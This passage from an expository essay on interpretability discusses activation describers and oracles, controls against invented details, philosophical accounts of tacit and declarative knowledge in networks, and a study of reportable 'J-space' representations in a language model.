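| Rebuild the activation from the description | Descriptions too vague to identify it | False details |
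| Change the activation | Answers that ignore the changed content | Whether the target uses that content |

Removing the activations is the weakest control, because the describer has never received such an input and may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. A separate model trained without activations is a stricter comparison. Shuffling the activations helps because each vector still looks normal. The diffusion oracle did better with the right activations than with shuffled ones or none.

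A random encoder tests something else, namely what the encoder's training contributed, as in LiMBeR's comparison of BEiT with its random version.

Natural language autoencoders are based on rebuilding the activation, but their descriptions can still contain false statements. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the risk that the two models develop a private code.

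The most direct test is to change the activation and see whether the description changes. As with CorText's altered brain scans, though, a changed description shows only that the describer uses the activation's content, not that the target network does.

An example with invented numbers shows how to read the first two controls together. The conservation group trains an oracle on its encoder and asks 1,000 questions about frames from the mudflat. The oracle answers 70 per cent correctly with the real activations, 55 per cent with activations shuffled between frames, and 52 per cent with none.

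The questions alone are enough for 52 per cent. Activations from the wrong frame add three points, perhaps because they still convey that the scene is a mudflat. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. The remaining 15 points depend on the particular frame. Suppose the oracle either reads the answer from the activations or does as well as it did with shuffled ones. The share r of questions for which it reads the answer then follows from

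0.70 = r + (1 − r) × 0.55

which gives r = 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. An oracle with 70 per cent accuracy may thus have read only a third of its answers from the activations. The true share could be higher if the real activations sometimes led it away from a lucky guess.

Even those 15 points may not reflect information about the birds, because the oracle could be using the background if the frames differ in tide and light. To check, the group could shuffle the activations only between frames that look alike but show different species. If the score with these shuffled activations were 68 per cent, only two points would depend on what distinguishes the birds.

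### Attempts to reduce invention in 2026

Bauer and colleagues blamed part of the problem on the LatentQA questions. Many of these are about details of a prompt that may be hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them could reward guessing. To produce replacement questions, another language model divides the target's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but it might be answerable from that part's activations. This discourages text inversion.

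Changing this dataset alone raised the oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale that corrects for chance. Further changes, such as supplying activations from five layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435. At first, the new questions led the oracle to invent details more often, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to its answers becoming more specific. The later changes raised the score for avoiding invented details from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent.

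They also tried discarding uncertain answers. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were correct. But this left only 19.4 per cent of the items, so the filter also discarded more than half of the correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues' method, AVPO, rebuilds the text from an activation without access to the question. A separate frozen model then answers from the rebuilt text, which a person can inspect. During training, AVPO samples eight reconstructions of each text and favours those that preserve the general meaning, the details, and the names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO scored 0.624 overall, compared with 0.492 for the best existing method. The same model judged the reconstructions in training and scored the final test,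 so part of the gain may come from fitting that model's scoring.

A test on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes used different scoring. Three existing describers, the rebuilding method before and after preference training, and a model with no information about the patient gave these results:

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing describers | 1–9% | 87–99% | 99–100% |
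| Rebuilding the text, before preference training | 0% | 6% | 96% |
| Rebuilding the text, after preference training | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The rebuilding method invented far fewer names, but it hardly ever recovered the right one. It mostly left the name out, which is less misleading than inventing one. The version without preference training usually preserved the patient's sex, but after preference training the sex was no easier to recover than with no information at all.

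Bauer et al. and Zhao et al. tested their remedies only on language models. AVPO also explicitly aims for text inversion. This makes errors easier to find, but it rewards the describer for recovering the target's input text rather than for reporting what the target computed from it.

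## Does verbal report show declarative knowledge?

Suppose a describer passes every control. It describes a photograph as showing a large animal on dry grassland, and the description changes when researchers change the encoder's activations. The encoder clearly contributed to the description. It may already have contained the knowledge that a large animal was on the grass, or it may have contained only a pattern that the language model turned into that statement.

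The encoder may have had the knowledge all along, the language model may supply it, or only the two together may have it. A fourth possible answer is that the usual notion of a proposition is too narrow for the question.

### Was the knowledge already there?

The best argument for crediting the encoder is that a simple connector adds little. The single matrix in LiMBeR could hardly identify pictures of large animals by itself, and the captions were much worse when the encoder had random weights.

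Networks can also learn distinctions that nobody labelled for them. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, describe a small network that Hinton trained in 1986 on the family trees of an Italian and an English family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. Yet some hidden units learned to respond to properties such as nationality. A connector attached to those units could have reported "Italian" without creating the distinction.

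The reply is that the encoder may distinguish things without representing the proposition that the interface reports. The connector learns in training which English word goes with which pattern. When researchers removed zebras from a connector's training captions, the system almost never named a zebra, although its encoder had learned to classify zebras. Cleeremans and colleagues make a related objection about Hinton's network, which responds differently to Italians and the English but can't use nationality for anything except completing family relationships.

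### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for it

This objection comes from a 1993 paper by the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. They wrote that what a trained network has is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system" (quoted in Dennett 1993, *Learning and Labeling*). The network can use the knowledge for the task it learned, but can't separate one part and apply it elsewhere. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that people also form new, more usable representations of what they have already learned, a process Karmiloff-Smith called representational redescription.

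McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, gives one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. French-speaking children first use "un mouchoir" correctly for a handkerchief. Later they may say "un de mouchoir" when they mean exactly one handkerchief, an error that marks the difference between "a" and "one". The error then disappears, and the children speak as they did at first. But Karmiloff-Smith believed that they now had a different representation, which they could use to plan what to say. If she was right, we can't tell from correct speech alone which kind of representation produced it.

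Clark and Karmiloff-Smith asked whether it would be enough to give a network a mechanism that produces verbal labels for its implicit knowledge, which is roughly what a language interface does. They doubted it because they thought human language was more likely to be a product of redescription than its cause. Dennett disagreed, suggesting that children first repeat words such as "hot" without much understanding, and that the words then become objects they can store, compare and reconsider. A polar bear has many skills for dealing with snow, but on Dennett's view it can't consider snow in general because it has no language.

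Even on his view, attaching a describer to a frozen encoder would not be enough, because the encoder never receives the describer's words and processes the next picture as before. A child, by contrast, can use the word "hot" in later thinking. McClelland raises a similar concern about networks that his former student Andrew Lampinen built. These networks represent a game strategy as a pattern of activations, and another network can turn a winning strategy into a losing one. Karmiloff-Smith meant redescription to be something learners do for themselves, but McClelland notes that Lampinen did that part of the work. Researchers who build language interfaces likewise decide which activations to describe and train the connector to describe them.

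### Networks that monitor other networks

Cleeremans and colleagues built simulations to explore what a system would need to access its own representations. In one, a first network with 20 input units for the shape of the digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units learned to recognise ten digits. A second network received only the 5 hidden activations and had to reproduce the state of all 35 units in the first.

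After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second network's error had fallen further than the first's. Cleeremans and colleagues infer that the hidden activations contained information that the first network could not yet use. The comparison is rather loose because the networks had different tasks, the researchers measured each error relative to its own starting value, and 5 of the second network's 35 outputs only had to copy its input.

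The second network is somewhat like a describer that produces numbers instead of words. It reproduces what the first network represents, but doesn't indicate whether the first network is right. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) think that a system also needs to represent itself as having the knowledge. They take this from Dienes and Perner, who distinguished degrees of explicitness. A system can represent a content explicitly ("there is a sandpiper") without explicitly representing its attitude towards that content ("I know that there is a sandpiper").

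Pasquali and colleagues modeled the second kind of explicitness with networks that bet on their own answers. One simulation was based on GY, a patient with blindsight, who can respond to some things in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. In an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, GY located faint stimuli in his blind field better than chance but did not bet well on his answers.

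The first network in this simulation received a pattern and learned to reproduce it. Its most active output unit counted as its answer about where the stimulus was. For each input xᵢ and the matching output yᵢ, a comparator unit calculated

cᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ

These differences then passed to two units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The second network learned to bet high when the answer was correct and low when it was wrong, though the comparator needed no training.

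Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 such networks and tested them on the original patterns and on noisier versions, which represented the faint stimuli. The first two rows below give their results, and the last two are calculated from their numbers.

| | Noisy patterns | Clear patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Good bets (high if correct, low if wrong) | 48.5% | 66.0% |
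| High bets after a correct answer | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| High bets after a wrong answer | 9.3% | 22.5% |

Noise hardly affected the answers but reduced good bets to about half of all trials. Pasquali and colleagues call this chance level and regard it as a good match to GY's behaviour.

The lower rows suggest another explanation. Even with noisy patterns, the networks bet high about four times as often after correct answers as after wrong ones. They could still distinguish the two fairly well, and had mostly become more cautious. A network that always bet high would have made 78.5 per cent good bets without monitoring its accuracy at all, so the share of good bets is a poor measure of whether a system has access to its own accuracy. Activation oracles have a similar problem. Their written confidence is useless, but agreement among their repeated answers partly separates right from wrong.

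In another simulation, the second network learned to bet on random patterns before the first network learned an artificial grammar, so the second network's betting skill did not depend on that grammar. A describer with a comparable skill might indicate that an encoder represents an unfamiliar bird poorly. Training on captions doesn't reward this, because captions describe the picture, not the quality of the encoder's representation.

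Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, in *Learning to Be Conscious*, still treat redescription as the main way a monitoring system learns about another system's states. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* proposes a stricter standard, which requires the monitoring system to represent the computation that produces those states, for example by using the monitored system's weights. A describer that receives only activations would not meet this standard. However, these are theories of consciousness, and a network could meet the four working criteria for declarative-style knowledge without being conscious.

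### Does the language model supply the proposition?

A sceptic could say that the encoder has at most tacit knowledge, or merely conforms to a rule, and that the language model turns this into a proposition. The best argument for this is that the same visual tokens can support many statements, such as "yellow" in answer to one question and "metallic" in answer to another. The encoder's vectors don't determine which statement the system makes, and the language model provides the grammar and the words.

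Budding uses Davies's account of tacit knowledge, but Davies denied that neural networks had even tacit knowledge. His account requires internal states to have a semantic description and a syntactic structure, and it requires causal systematicity, meaning a single mechanism for each rule. Budding argues that large language models can meet all three requirements.

Some of the evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a language model to associate the Eiffel Tower with Berlin instead of Paris. The edited model also stated that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. We would expect the edit to change this related answer if both answers relied on the same internal structure.

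An image encoder would need its own experiments of this kind. Testing a classifier on a photograph of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show whether the classifier's behaviour fits a rule about ears or one about pupils, but not whether a single mechanism applies that rule.

The sceptic's position also has a more basic problem, because the language model is a neural network too. On Davies's account it has no explicit knowledge either, so it has no store of explicit propositions to draw on. It has at most tacit knowledge that produces sentences. Some of a statement's structure can also come from the encoder. If the system reports that the sandpiper is to the left of the stint, the language model can't have learned that arrangement from text, because it depends on which patches of the picture contain which bird.

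Budding distinguishes two senses of "tacit", and neither makes the language model the source of the knowledge. In one sense, knowledge is tacit when people need special tools and a lot of interpretation to identify it. A good interface would then make the encoder's knowledge less tacit without changing the encoder. In the other sense, knowledge is tacit only if nobody could describe the relevant structures in meaningful terms, even in principle. An accurate description would then show that the knowledge was already explicit, in this sense, before anyone attached the interface.

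### Does only the combined system know?

We usually say that a person, rather than their visual cortex, knows that there is a bird on the mud. Similarly, the knowledge might belong to the combined system even if neither the encoder nor the language model has it.

The main argument for this view is that declarative knowledge is flexible, and flexibility depends on how the parts of a system work together. In *Putting knowledge to work*, Browne (1997) describes redescription as turning procedural knowledge into declarative knowledge. He attributes flexibility to the ability to articulate knowledge and integrate it into inferences, and argues that availability to consciousness does not clearly explain anything further. The encoder and the language model, for example, can infer where a photograph might have been taken only when they work together.

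But the comparison with a person has limits. The parts of a brain develop together and exchange signals in both directions, whereas a frozen encoder sends vectors to the language model and receives nothing back. Crediting the whole system can also hide a lucky guess, in which the language model gives the right answer without using the picture. Experiments on language models also show that information can be present in a system and affect its output without being available for report.

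### Reportable contents in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether the contents a language model can report play a special role inside it. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace shared by many processes. They take no position on whether language models have experiences. Most of the results are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

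Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one activation at layer ℓ and position t on one activation in the final layer, at the same or a later position t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The lens then applies the model's own output matrix W_U:

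lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and the result is a score for each word in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the way the model uses the activation in one text.

The lens gives each word its own direction in the activations. Combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. At any one position, the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

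In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely words in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the outside part at the same strength.

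The J-space also affected reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to "6". Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials. Replacing "France" with "China" changed answers about the capital, the language and the continent, which suggests that several processes used the same representation. Swaps of this kind were less reliable in a broader test, where 76 of 192 worked, or 101 at double strength.

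Two further experiments separate using information from reporting it. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

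In the second case, the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, which requires some record of line length. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the line length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-breaking with blindsight, because the information affects behaviour but isn't in a form the model can report.

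They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. At the highest strength, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification was nearly unaffected. Translation also got much worse, so the affected tasks aren't simply the hard ones. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks depend on the J-space.

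This is good evidence that reportable contents can work differently from the rest of a network's contents. The lens is built to find directions that make words more likely, so its link with report is partly a result of its construction. The link with silent reasoning is more interesting because it doesn't follow from that construction.

The lens covers only concepts whose names are single tokens, so a rare species name would probably appear in pieces, if at all. Its output was mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, perhaps because the lens doesn't work well there. It also returns a list of words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different propositions.

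The study tested only language models, not a separate image encoder. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space may be organised around words because words are the model's only output. There is no obvious reason why an encoder that outputs vectors would develop anything similar. They predict that models able to generate pictures could develop a visual part of the workspace. It would be interesting to test this prediction in models with modal aphasia.

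The results mean that connecting an encoder to a language model doesn't guarantee that the language model can access everything the encoder provides. A bird's species could influence a caption without entering the part of the language model that supports flexible answers. Researchers would have to check each kind of information separately.

### Do propositions have to resemble sentences?

Chalmers offers a way to ask what an encoder represents without requiring its representations to look like sentences. His distinction between concepts and propositions matters because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He also distinguishes propositions from attitudes, since a network could treat the same proposition as a description of the world, a goal or a supposition.

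Chalmers then widens the category to generalized propositional attitudes, which can have map-like contents, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings. He even counts a thermostat as having these attitudes, since it plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

By this standard, an encoder could have content that is true or false before anyone connects a language model to it. If its patch vectors represent a large animal on the left and grass on the right, they misrepresent a scene in which the animal is on the right. The argument for this standard is that we can apply it to animals and machines without first deciding whether they have minds.

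One objection is that a standard a thermostat can meet shows little about knowledge, because it leaves out the flexibility that distinguishes declarative memory from a fixed response. Attitudes are also harder to identify in an encoder than in a thermostat. A thermostat's measured temperature and its target affect the heating in different ways, but an image encoder might produce nearly the same vector for a photograph of a sandpiper and a realistic painting of one, with nothing to mark only the photograph as a record of a real bird.

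Still, Chalmers's approach seems the most useful of the four because it lets researchers establish what an encoder represents before they ask how flexibly a system can use it.

### One network before and after

BEiT, the encoder trained only on images, is a suitable test case. Its captions in LiMBeR suggested that it separated animals much better by build and habitat than by name. The table applies the four criteria to BEiT with and without the interface.

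| Criterion | BEiT alone | BEiT with a matrix and GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Content that can be true or false | Probably, if map-like content counts | Yes |
| Answers to questions not fixed in training | No | Yes, though often wrong |
| Combination with other knowledge | Not shown | Yes, mostly with facts from GPT-J |
| Belongs to the perception network | Yes, for what it encodes and uses | Only the part that depends on BEiT's activations |

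For a photograph of a rhinoceros on dry grass, BEiT's vectors may correctly represent a large, heavy animal in open country. GPT-J then turns these vectors into "an elephant", which is false, so the interface has made the content more clearly propositional but less accurate.

The second criterion shows a clearer change. BEiT learned to predict hidden parts of pictures, and to get other information from it, a researcher has to train a new probe. With GPT-J attached, a user can ask whether the animal is likely to live in a forest. For the third criterion, the user could ask whether someone might have photographed this animal in the wild in South America. GPT-J would combine BEiT's information about the kind of animal with what it learned in its own training about where such animals live. It could correctly answer no even if it mistook the rhinoceros for an elephant, since neither lives wild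 there.

The fourth criterion requires an intervention. Researchers could change the part of BEiT's vectors that represents the animal's build, leave the part that represents the grass unchanged, and ask both questions again. If the answers changed to suit a different animal, researchers could attribute that part of the answers to BEiT. If the answers stayed the same, GPT-J might have inferred them from the grass.

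BEiT's weights are the same in both columns of the table, so adding the interface can't have given BEiT itself the ability to answer new questions or draw inferences. Those abilities belong to the combined system, even when the answer depends on something BEiT learned without words.
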